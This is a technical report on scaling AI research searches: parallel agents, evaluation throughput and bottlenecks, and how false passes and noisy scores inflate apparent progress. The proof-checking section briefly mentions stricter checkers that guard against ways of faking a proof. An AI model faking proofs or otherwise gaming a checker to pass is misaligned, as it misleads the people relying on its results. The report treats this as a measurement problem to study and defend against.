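For 72 GPU-hours, the best plan is to run six workers for 12 hours each, which gives a predicted rank of 68.5, compared with 63 for one worker running for 72 hours. Any number of workers from four to eight gives almost the same prediction. With four times the budget, the best plan is to double both the number of workers and the hours each one runs.

The formula is less reliable for larger numbers of workers. It predicts that going from four workers to eight will add 4 points after 24 hours, but the measured gain was only 0.6, and after 72 hours the four-worker version was slightly ahead. It also assumes that enough workers or time would bring the rank close to 100, but in a competition on detecting toxic comments, the rank was 8.1 after 3 hours and only 8.4 after 72.

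The best split may also change with the model. When the team refitted the formula to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it kept b the same, assuming that b depends on the search system and not on the model, and got a = 2.673 and c = 0.481. With these values, the best number of workers for 192 GPU-hours would fall from ten to four. That drop may not be real, because the new fit greatly underestimates the model's performance in the first three hours.

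### How the best split changes with the budget

AIRA2's workers share what they find, but many other searches run several separate copies and keep the best result. Oved and colleagues ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks. They then calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and steps by averaging over the possible groups of runs. This let them compare thousands of splits between the number of runs and their length without running more searches.

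The table shows two of the tasks. PRISM is about scheduling work on servers that run language models, and Cloudcast is about sending data between cloud services cheaply. Each split is the number of starts times the number of steps, and the scores are for full-length runs.

| Task and method | Best split, up to 800 proposals | Best split, up to 8,000 | Score from 1 start | Score from 40 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
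| PRISM, EvoX | 4 × 196 | 32 × 60 | 26.254 | 26.256 |
| PRISM, OpenEvolve | 36 × 22 | 32 × 171 | 26.240 | 26.256 |
| PRISM, AdaEvolve | 7 × 115 | 40 × 136 | 26.285 | 26.788 |
| Cloudcast, EvoX | 6 × 134 | 40 × 134 | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |
| Cloudcast, OpenEvolve | 5 × 162 | 40 × 158 | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| Cloudcast, AdaEvolve | 7 × 114 | 40 × 83 | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |

The best method changed with the budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one start and the best with forty. Someone who compared single runs would have chosen AdaEvolve, even for a search large enough for EvoX to win. The same switch happened on a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle.

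On PRISM, the scores of EvoX and OpenEvolve barely changed between one start and forty. EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones, but this contrast may reflect tiny differences in score. The choice mattered more on Cloudcast, where the best split was similar for all three methods. With ten times the budget, the best number of starts rose about six- to eightfold, while the best number of steps stayed the same or fell. No one tested more than forty starts, so the best number may be higher.

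Xing and colleagues found that the best split also depends on the problem, even with a single search method. In their setup, several proposals can start from the same best candidate at each step. Circle packing went best with more steps and fewer proposals at each, although many splits did almost equally well. Spacing 16 points evenly needed a balance between the number of steps and the number of proposals per step. Their explanation is that the models seldom propose the right kind of algorithm for the spacing problem, so trying several at once makes it more likely that one is worth refining.

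In equation discovery, the most important setting was width, the number of formulas proposed in parallel in each round. Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, had small open models propose formulas to fit data from biology and materials science. They tested budgets from 1 to 128 proposals and varied how many were made in each round, and results from one round could guide the next. The best width was usually between proposing one formula at a time and proposing them all at once, and it generally rose with the budget. The rule for selecting candidates mattered much less, usually changing results by no more than two percentage points.

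Greater width also saved time. On the biology tasks, producing 32 candidates per round instead of one made the search about five times as fast, cutting the running time from 7,622 seconds to 1,586. Accuracy on the data used in the search rose slightly, from 96.5% to 98.4%.

### Teams of agents that communicate

AIRA2's workers share candidates through a central database. Park and colleagues gave agents more freedom to communicate. Each team worked in a shared directory, where agents recorded their findings, failures and scores. The agents had no assigned roles, but each had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only if it had clearly done better.

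The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The newest models solve these games easily, so the experiment used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to leave room for improvement. Teams of three communicating agents solved 4.6% of the games, about as many as 13 independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, about as many as 33 independent agents. Each communicating agent was thus worth roughly four to seven independent ones.

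Independent agents needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as teams of five to reach the same success rate, even though a team used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents. This comparison at equal success rates depends on only four of the 25 games, because the teams never solved the rest. On one of the four, all 64 single attempts failed, while teams succeeded 65% of the time.

Communication also helped in a contest to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow and its score stalled for about half an hour. A second agent read the idea in the shared log and wrote a faster version, and a third extended the rule to count the rectangle's edges as well. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone. The two methods had the same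 total running time over all trials, but these scores come from the single best run of each.

Independent agents did better than communicating agents when each agent had a small budget. An agent needs enough budget to discover something before it has anything useful to share. On ARC-AGI-3, the independent agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. On both games tested, five communicating agents that split one agent's normal allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.

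Communication was also less useful without reliable scores along the way. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks and two independent ones solved 62.4%. The difference is small, and the comparison slightly favoured the independent agents because the grader counted the better of their two final answers. The agents could run some checks of their own, but these didn't always show which partial solution was better.

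Other forms of communication may need less feedback. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents asked others for help only when they needed particular information, and a small trained model decided which requests were worthwhile. Teams of five, seven and nine all did better than independent agents on a benchmark that uses everyday apps, by up to 17.5 percentage points on one measure.

### Restarting a search that has stalled

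Agents can still get stuck when they communicate. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with four parallel agents on the same total budget across four tasks. The parallel agents did better on three tasks but not on the fourth, training a small language model. On a programming contest problem, they improved by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget.

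The agents reasoned less and made smaller changes as their sessions grew longer. A single agent's edits on the contest problem shrank from about 100 lines to a few by the time it had spent four dollars. On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated chip, single agents spent about two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced no new candidate.

The team then took stalled searches and either continued them or restarted them from the best candidate, deleting the rest of the history. Each agent made 30 more proposals. The results are averages over three repeats on the contest problem.

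| Set-up | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting | Cost of continuing | Cost of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four communicating agents | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Restarting used less compute because the model no longer had to process a long history with every proposal. The gains from restarting varied a lot between repeated runs, especially for the communicating team, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

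ByteDance found that one continuous run beat six fresh starts, but its fresh starts began from nothing, while these agents kept the best candidate, which already contained most of the useful discoveries. The models and tasks were also different. It may be best to keep good candidates for the whole search but clear an agent's history when its progress stalls.

### Faster thinking or more copies

All these comparisons keep the speed of the model fixed. The 2025 forum post that set limits of one second and one cent per evaluation argues that running a model faster will matter far more than running more copies of it. The main reason is that new ideas build on old ones. One fast agent can test an idea and use the result in the next, while parallel agents produce a batch of ideas that all start from the same knowledge. The post compares this with human research, where ten years of work clearly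 achieves more than one, but a country with ten times as many people doesn't obviously produce ten times as many ideas.

Running all the layers of a model takes 1 to 10 milliseconds per token, which gives 100 to 1,000 tokens per second. The post at first assumed that models could reach 100,000 tokens per second, about 30,000 times the speed of human speech, because it used the time for one layer, 10 microseconds, as the time for the whole model. The author corrected the advantage over humans to about 100 times.

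Current speeds fit the corrected figure fairly well. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, and says this is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode. *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (Gizchina, 2026) reports a slightly higher speed for a trillion-weight model on an ordinary eight-GPU server. The last column assumes that people speak at about 3 tokens per second, which is only a rough guide to how fast they think.

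| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 23 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 250 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | over 1,000 | over 330 |

The post is right that, in principle, a speedup is at least as useful as the same increase in copies, as long as evaluations speed up too. A model that runs eight times as fast can work on eight attempts in turn, but eight copies at the original speed can't complete a single chain of steps any sooner than one copy can.

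But using all the extra speed on one long run doesn't seem to be the best plan. A single AIRA2 worker running for 24 hours does about as much work as one eight times as fast would do in three. The single worker reached a rank of 56.8 in 24 hours, while eight workers that shared with one another reached 59.9 in three. That difference is within the margin of error, but it grew with more compute. Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves on two of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it did worse than a team of five in both. The post's argument applies better to copies that share nothing, which soon stopped improving in AIRA2.

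Faster token generation also helps less when evaluations are slow. Suppose a proposal takes 20,000 tokens, which a model generates in 4.9 minutes at 68 tokens per second or 27 seconds at 750. If an evaluation takes one second, the higher speed makes each step of writing and evaluating a proposal almost 11 times as fast. With four-minute evaluations, the longest Sander's script allows, the step is only twice as fast, and with one-hour evaluations it is about 7% faster.

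The number of copies can also be increased more than their speed. The fastest service in the table is about 15 times as fast as the slowest, whereas Park and colleagues mention an OpenAI mathematics result that came from roughly 10,000 agents working at once. Speed probably matters most in searches with quick evaluations and many steps that depend on one another.

### Choosing a width from a small pilot

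Oved and colleagues consider it an open question how to predict the best split without first testing many of them. Lin and colleagues recommend a small pilot that tries widths in powers of two. Together with the other results, their advice suggests a simple rule for choosing a width:

1. Check that the evaluator gives partial credit. If it only passes or fails candidates, use independent attempts, because there is little to share until one succeeds.
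2. Spend about a tenth of the budget on short runs at three or more widths. Give every run the same number of evaluations, let attempts share their results, and repeat each width at least three times.
3. Choose the width with the best average score. If the widths differ by less than repeats of the same width do, choose the widest, because it will finish soonest.
4. Increase the width for the full search by the square root of the increase in budget, as AIRA2's formula suggests.

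For example, suppose the budget is 10,000 evaluations. The pilot could test 1, 4 and 16 attempts at a time, with three runs of 96 evaluations at each setting, for a total of 864. That leaves 9,136 evaluations, about 95 times as many as in one pilot run. If 4 attempts at a time did best, the full search should run about 39 at a time, which is 4 times the square root of 95. Each attempt would then have about 234 steps.

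The square root is only a starting point, because AIRA2's formula comes from runs with at most eight workers and the best number of separate starts on Cloudcast grew faster than the square root. A forecaster with a large budget should repeat the comparison partway through, with a few numbers of parallel attempts close to the predicted one.

A search made up of separate runs can also shift effort between them as scores arrive. Xing and colleagues did this with ten runs and 512 model calls in total on a problem about placing 11 points in a triangle. With Qwen3-8B, a single run reached 68% of the best published result on average, and ten runs that received calls at random reached 72%. Giving more calls to the promising runs raised this to 87%, although the results varied widely. Pools of 5 to 20 runs usually worked best, while 50 runs left too few calls for each.

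A single long run may take too long to be an option, however well it would score. If writing a proposal takes five minutes and evaluating it takes four, a single chain of 9,136 steps would take 57 days. Running 39 attempts at a time would complete the same number of steps in about 35 hours, if the evaluator can test 39 candidates at once.

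## Counting evaluations and finding the limiting input

The 35-hour estimate for 39 parallel attempts assumes that the evaluator can test each candidate as soon as it is ready. Each attempt spends four of every nine minutes in testing, so about 17 candidates are in testing at any moment. An evaluator that can test only six at once could finish 90 an hour, and the 9,136 evaluations would then take more than four days. Anyone forecasting the pace of a search has to count how many evaluations the search can complete and work out what would raise that number.

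### Three ways to count

In the simplest case, one set of machines runs the model and another tests the candidates. If the model can propose P candidates an hour and the evaluator can test E, then

rate = min(P, E)

If the model proposes 120 candidates an hour and the evaluator can test 90, the search completes 90 evaluations an hour. A faster model only makes the queue longer. Increasing the evaluator's capacity by a third raises the rate to 120 an hour, after which the model's proposal rate becomes the limit.

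Often both activities draw on one budget C, such as a sum of money or a pool of GPU-hours. If a proposal costs g and an evaluation costs e, then

rate = C / (g + e)

The table shows how many candidates $1,000 buys when each costs $1 in total, and how that number changes if proposals become ten times cheaper.

| Proposal | Evaluation | Candidates at first | With cheaper proposals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
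| $0.90 | $0.10 | 1,000 | 5,263 | 5.3 times |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 1,000 | 1,818 | 1.8 times |
| $0.10 | $0.90 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 1.1 times |

The choice of evaluator can move a task from one end of this table towards the other. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. The Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it cost $66 with a small model, but would have cost about $830 with o1. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the same budget would buy 4.4 times as many graded attempts with the small grader, but only 1.4 times as many with o1 as the grader.

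In a strictly serial search, each proposal waits for the previous result. If a proposal takes time t_g and an evaluation takes t_e, then

rate = 1 / (t_g + t_e)

| Evaluation time | Rounds a day, 60-second proposals | Rounds a day, 6-second proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,416 | 12,343 |
| 1 minute | 720 | 1,309 |
| 1 hour | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| 9 hours | 2.66 | 2.67 |

Like the faster chips discussed earlier, a faster model helps less as evaluations get slower, and it makes almost no difference when an evaluation takes nine hours.

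Many real searches combine these cases. When W serial attempts run in parallel, the rate is W / (t_g + t_e) until the model or the evaluator reaches its capacity. In AIRA2, for example, the number of experiments rises almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

### What one evaluation costs

Proof checking is usually the kind of evaluation that takes the least computation. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) timed their Lean checking service on 5,000 competition-style proofs. On a machine with eight virtual processor cores, it checked 2.09 proofs a second, or about 180,000 a day. If a model took a minute to write each proof, about 125 copies would have to run at once to keep the machine busy. Two stricter checkers, which guard against rare ways of faking a proof, took about 10 and 99 times as long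 on a typical proof.

Other sets of proofs can take much longer to check. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 1,024 proofs with 64 Lean workers took about 420 seconds. That is 26 worker-seconds per proof, compared with less than 4 for Xin and colleagues. Throughput also grows more slowly than the number of workers. In tests of *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026), a service for the proof checker Isabelle, 32 workers completed 24 times as many checks as one worker.

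Code tests typically take seconds or minutes. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured agents on three coding benchmarks. The average session took between 21.5 and 95.4 seconds, depending on the benchmark, and running commands and tests took about 39% of the time.

Simulations take more computation, partly because their results are noisy. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) used search to design programs that recover data from radio signals. The evaluator simulated many transmissions to estimate how often a program failed, and timed the program on a GPU. The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many. For a program that fails on 1% of blocks of data, 10,000 simulated blocks produce about 100 failures,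 which gives an error of about 10% of the failure rate. Reducing the error to 1% of the failure rate would take a million blocks.

Timing a program also requires the type of chip it will eventually run on. A large computing cluster may have many free machines but none with that chip.

Each of the two wireless tasks took about four days on 16 GPUs, plus about $2,500 in model fees. For the first task, the search produced 1,890 working candidates, which works out to about 49 GPU-minutes and $1.32 in fees per candidate. Those figures cover more than one evaluation, because agents tested several drafts and the system then tuned the settings of each finished program. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, the GPU time would cost about $2.03 per candidate. If the model were free, the same money would pay for only about 65% more candidates, and the search would probably be little faster,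 because the system spent most of its running time on evaluation.

Training models is slower still. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks. AIRA2 stops any single run of code after nine hours. At the estimated rates, eight GPUs would evaluate between 24 and 480 candidates in three days, far fewer than the thousands that AlphaEvolve needs.

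Thorough testing multiplies the cost of training on The Well, a collection of 16 physics datasets. Researchers test a new model architecture by training it on every dataset at five learning rates, for 12 hours each time. That makes 80 training runs and 960 H100-hours, or about $2,400 by Hugging Face's estimate. A search through 1,000 architectures would cost $2.4 million before any model fees. Testing one architecture takes 12 hours on 80 chips, or 40 days on a single chip.

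Laboratory experiments can take months. If each experiment takes one month and they run one after another, a search can complete only 12 a year, however fast the model is. Running experiments in parallel is therefore the main way to test more candidates.

The table compares these cases on a common scale. The daily figures are rough calculations from the numbers above, except those for data analysis, which come from the time limits in a study of 12 scientific tasks described below.

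| Type of evaluation | Time per candidate | Candidates a day |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | about half a second per machine | 180,000 per machine |
| Coding session, including the model's time | 22 to 95 seconds | 900 to 4,000, one at a time |
| Scientific data analysis | at most 3 to 40 minutes | at least 36 to 480, one at a time |
| Simulation and GPU timing | about 49 GPU-minutes | 30 per GPU |
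| Training a model for a competition | 1.2 to 24 hours | 1 to 20 per GPU |
| Testing an architecture on The Well | 960 H100-hours | one every 40 days per chip |
| Laboratory work | up to months | a few a year, one at a time |

### Processors and test environments

Language models run mostly on GPUs, but many evaluators run on ordinary processors. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten AI agent applications. In five of them, tools and test environments took at least as much time as the model. A faster GPU increases the share of time spent on tools and environments. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), the model took about 88% of one application's running time on a system with a weaker GPU, but 77% on a system with a stronger one.

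A machine's memory can also limit the number of tests. Agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. Chang and colleagues measured one session's sandbox using up to 28 GB. Choi and colleagues used a machine with 216 GB, which could safely hold only seven sandboxes that large, even if its processor could handle more.

Starting these environments takes time too. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), preparing the sandbox and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time on coding tasks, and the model took 40% to 45%. Keeping environments ready in advance would make each task run at most 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

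More processor cores don't always speed up agents' work. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), clock speed had the largest effect on how long an agent's commands took, and its effect grew when several agents ran at once. Choi and colleagues found that the disk was the main limit on one coding benchmark. The agents' programs wrote about 200 MB a second, close to the disk's maximum of 207, so the processor spent much of its time waiting.

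Running too many tests at once can slow them all down. Choi and colleagues tried limiting the number of simultaneous commands to the number of processor cores. Question-answering tasks that searched a large local collection of text became 3.2 times as fast on average, but software repairs took 2.8 times as long because commands that needed little processor time now had to queue. Finding the best number of simultaneous tests therefore requires a trial with the actual evaluator.

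### Ways to save evaluations

The easiest way to save time is to avoid repeating set-up work. Before checking a proof, Lean normally loads a large library of mathematics. In Xin and colleagues' test, reloading it for every proof halved the throughput without changing any of the 5,000 verdicts. Keeping the library loaded saved about 10 seconds per check in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025). *VERITAS* (2026) uses another method, putting many candidate proofs in one file. If loading takes 10 seconds and each proof takes one, checking 32 proofs takes 352 seconds separately but 42 in one batch.

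Other savings come at the price of losing some good candidates. Suppose a screening test costs c, sends a share k of all candidates to the full evaluation, and lets through a share h of the good ones. Screening lowers the cost of finding a good candidate only if

(g + c + ke) / h < g + e

Testing on a small sample can show which candidates deserve a full evaluation. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut the computing needed for a broad test of language models by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best comparable method reduced computing by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long run with its own random variation. There was no general method for tests that involve training a model. These figures come from benchmarking, which aims to rank every model. A search only has to keep its best candidates, so it may be able to reduce computing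 further.

An evaluator can stop early on candidates that take too long or start badly. For example, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treated any proof that took more than 15 seconds to check as a failure. Milikic and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, then rechecked some of the proofs that had timed out with a longer limit. Of those whose checks then finished, 58.1% were valid. Only 3.6% of candidates had timed out, so the overall loss was small, but a time limit may do more harm on hard problems that need long proofs.

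A search that runs training experiments can save time by stopping the weaker runs in stages. Training 16 models for 12 hours each takes 192 hours. Training all 16 for one hour, the best four for another three hours and the best one for another eight takes 36 hours. But a model that learns slowly at first may be stopped before it can overtake the others.

Testing an architecture on one dataset from The Well with one learning rate would take 12 hours instead of 960, but the search might then favour architectures that suit that dataset or learning rate. Another way to save time is to calculate many results in advance and let later searches look them up. NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for small image-recognition models, took more than 100 years of chip time to produce. That is at least 876,000 hours, so if each search would otherwise need 100 hours of training, the table saves time overall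 only after about 8,760 searches. Searches that rely on the table are also limited to the designs it contains.

*Predicted scores.* Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. On one H100, their predictor processed 3.5 candidates a second, 4.2 times as many as 64 Lean workers. It was right 87.8% of the time and kept 97.4% of the valid proofs. Since 40.8% of the proofs in the test set were valid, these figures imply that it accepted about 51% of all candidates and that more than a fifth of those were invalid. Screening candidates with the predictor could therefore roughly halve the number Lean has to check, but Lean would still have to check every proof that passed.

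The team also used the predictions to speed up training, where scoring had taken 40% of each step. Lean and the predictor ran at the same time. When the predictor finished, after about 90 seconds, the system kept the results Lean had produced and used predictions for the rest. This made each step about 31% shorter, and the share of test problems solved at the first attempt was almost unchanged (62.2%, compared with 62.4%). Giving Lean a 13-second limit took the same scoring time but produced a worse model. However, training the predictor took 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked.

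### Choosing proposals before testing them

A selector that works on more than one kind of task could save evaluations in fields where no fast check exists. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, trained one on 12 scientific tasks, including analysing gene activity, planning spacecraft routes and predicting brain activity. In their method, BVSR, the model first gets only limited information about the task, which leads it to propose more varied ideas. The selector then reads the full task description and the resulting programs, and discards half of the programs before testing.

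The selector is a language model with nine billion weights that gives each program a score s. In training, the team compared a program i from the top 5% with a program j from the rest, and minimised

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

This quantity is small when the better program has a much higher score, so the selector learns to keep the best programs without having to predict every result accurately. On 5,783 new proposals, the half it kept contained 82% of the top 5%, compared with 50% for random selection. Language models that judged the programs from written instructions did worse, even when they were given four similar programs with their results.

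Whether this saves money depends on the ratio of e to g. With k = 0.5, h = 0.82 and a selector that costs almost nothing to run, the inequality above holds only if an evaluation costs more than about 56% as much as a proposal. If evaluations are far more expensive than proposals, the same budget finds about 1.6 times as many top candidates with the selector as without it. If the two cost the same, it finds about 9% more, and if a proposal costs nine times as much as an evaluation, the selector makes the search less efficient.

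Xu and colleagues added BVSR to SimpleTES and compared it with the original system on five tasks. The version with BVSR reached the original's final score with fewer evaluations and finished higher on all five. On anomaly detection, for example, it scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the original. Separate tests of each part of BVSR on two tasks showed that both parts contributed.

The evaluations needed to train the selector make this less impressive. It learned from 40,733 proposals that the team had already tested on the same 12 tasks, an average of about 3,400 per task. Each search in the comparison made 1,600 proposals, so the training data took about twice as many evaluations as the search it was supposed to shorten. A long search could train a selector on its own early results with little extra work. A short search on a new task wouldn't produce enough results for that, so it would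 need a selector trained on other tasks, and the study didn't test whether one would work.

### Testing which input is the limit

Choi and colleagues' experiment is a good example of how to find a limit. They recorded the model's outputs once and replayed them so every run executed the same commands. They then varied the number of processor cores and the model's response time, with a new request arriving every two seconds. The table shows how much the average time per request changed.

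| Task | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores, original model speed | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores, model three times slower | Slowdown from the slower model, 2 cores | Slowdown from the slower model, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from local text | 13.0 times | 8.9 times | 1.01 times | 1.48 times |
| Web search | 1.04 times | 1.02 times | about 1.7 times | about 1.7 times |
| Software repair | 1.88 times | 1.09 times | 1.50 times | 2.59 times |

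The processor limited the first task, while web search depended much more on the model and on outside websites. In software repair, the limiting input depended on the settings. Extra cores helped a lot with the fast model and very little with the slow one, because slower responses left fewer commands competing for the processor.

The larger machine had four times as many cores, so it could complete at most about four times as many tasks in the same time. The rest of the 13-fold speed-up came from shorter queues. In a search, the number of evaluations completed per hour is therefore a better measure than the time each one takes.

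Even that count doesn't measure progress directly, since extra evaluations may add little to the score. In AIRA2's 24-hour results, doubling the GPUs from four to eight added only 0.6 points, while switching to the newer Gemini model added 9.7. With that many GPUs and that running time, model strength was probably the limiting input.

Removing a component can show that it helps, but not that it is the limiting input. When AIRA2 replaced the agents with single model calls that couldn't debug code or run small experiments, the rank fell by 5.5 points after 3 hours and 2.3 points after 72 hours. The agents' abilities were therefore useful, especially early on, but this doesn't show that improving them further would help more than a better model would.

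To test a planned search, a forecaster can first run a baseline a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. The forecaster can then change one input at a time, using a stronger model, more memory, more parallel attempts or a faster evaluator. Each trial should start from the same candidates and run for the same time, and the changes should cost about the same if possible. The input whose change raises the score most is probably the limiting one, provided that the gain is larger than the variation between baseline runs. After improving that input, the forecaster should repeat the test, because another input may have become the limit.

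A calculation can narrow the choice before any trials are run. In a serial search, if the model takes 40% of each cycle, making it 1% faster speeds up the search by about 0.4%. When attempts run in parallel, capacity limits also matter. The table uses the earlier search, with 39 attempts, five-minute proposals, four-minute evaluations and capacity to test six candidates at once.

| Set-up | Evaluations an hour |
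|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Model twice as fast | 90 |
| Twice as many attempts | 90 |
| Room for 12 tests | 180 |
| Room for 24 tests | 260 |
| Room for 24 tests and model twice as fast | 360 |

In the last row, the attempts and the testing places reach their limits together. Doubling either one alone adds nothing, but doubling both would double the rate. A forecaster who tried only the separate changes might wrongly conclude that the search couldn't go any faster. Halving the evaluation time would also raise the rate, to 520 evaluations an hour, because it frees testing places and shortens every attempt's cycle.

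## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

An evaluator that tests 520 candidates an hour has 520 chances an hour to accept a wrong solution, so speeding up the search produces both real solutions and false passes faster. If the evaluator is weak enough, most of the reported successes will be false, and a forecast based on their scores will overestimate progress.

### False passes and the number of attempts

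Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a real solution that the evaluator accepts, and a probability q of producing a false pass. The share of accepted candidates that are real is

p / (p + q)

Suppose a model solves a task in 0.1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts then produce about one real solution and ten false passes, so only about one in eleven accepted answers is correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that share, since a hundred thousand produce about 100 real solutions and 1,000 false passes.

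Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what this means for a search that submits one accepted candidate, chosen at random. The chance that the submission is real after k attempts is

p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the evaluator has accepted at least one attempt. With the same values of p and q, a thousand attempts include a real solution 63% of the time, but the search submits a real solution only 9% of the time. After ten thousand attempts, the candidates almost certainly include a real solution, but the chance of submitting one is still 9%.

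The share of accepted answers that are false also depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that this share rises as the model gets weaker, even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose the evaluator accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 8% of accepted answers are then false if the model is right in 10% of attempts, and about 91% are false if it is right in 0.1%.

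More search therefore makes the results on a set of tasks less reliable. The model solves the easy tasks early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are relatively common. The table shows this for the four equal groups of tasks used earlier, where p is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. It assumes that q is 0.001 for every task and that the search submits the first candidate the evaluator accepts.

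| Attempts per task | Tasks with a real solution among the attempts | Tasks with a submission | Tasks with a real submission | False share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| 100 | 43% | 49% | 42% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 88% | 60% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 100% | 62% | 38% |

Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 appears to solve another 12% of the tasks, but the real gain is about 2%.

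*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same problem in real programs. The team ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed the usual tests of two coding benchmarks. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the team penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are old, but the result still matters for exchange rates between models, because an evaluator that passes wrong programs makes a weak model with a lot of search look better than it is.

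Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. On that benchmark, taking a majority vote lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct, but it did not do so on a set of science questions.

### The optimizer's curse

Scores that vary by chance cause a different problem. Even if an evaluator is right on average, the candidate with the highest score probably got part of that score by luck. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated.

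The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. In an example reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), every option is equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of a thousand by the 3.24 given earlier. The curse is weaker when the options differ in quality, because the best option then tends to get the highest estimate. So it probably matters most late in a search, when the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise.

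Suppose that the true quality of candidates varies with standard deviation s and that the error of one evaluation has standard deviation e. If both follow a normal distribution, the part of a candidate's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 1 and e = 2, only a fifth of the lead is real. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates tested once each would score about 7.2 points above average but be only about 1.4 points better. Testing 62 candidates 16 times each would take almost the same number of evaluations and find one about 2.1 points better than average. Evaluations per hour would not reflect this advantage.

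Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores overstated accuracy in loops where a language model rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The tasks included classifying questions and solving mathematics word problems. When the loop scored every rewrite on the same 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In the worst case, sorting bank customers' questions, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while accuracy fell by 0.6, a drop within the margin of error.

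More items don't always lead to a better final result, because they leave less of the budget for new candidates. In tests of GEPA, a program that improves instructions by search, the real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. But with 16 items, the reported gains were far too high to be useful as forecasts. On the question-classification task, the reported improvement was 38.8 points, while the real one was 19.2.

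Quick tests can make the problem worse. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) scored candidates after one pass through the training data and later measured their results after 20 passes. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the quick scores were unrelated to the later results. Brute-force search had the highest average score in the quick test but the lowest average result after longer training. On another image dataset, SVHN, the quick scores predicted the later results well, so a forecaster has to check a quick test separately for each task.

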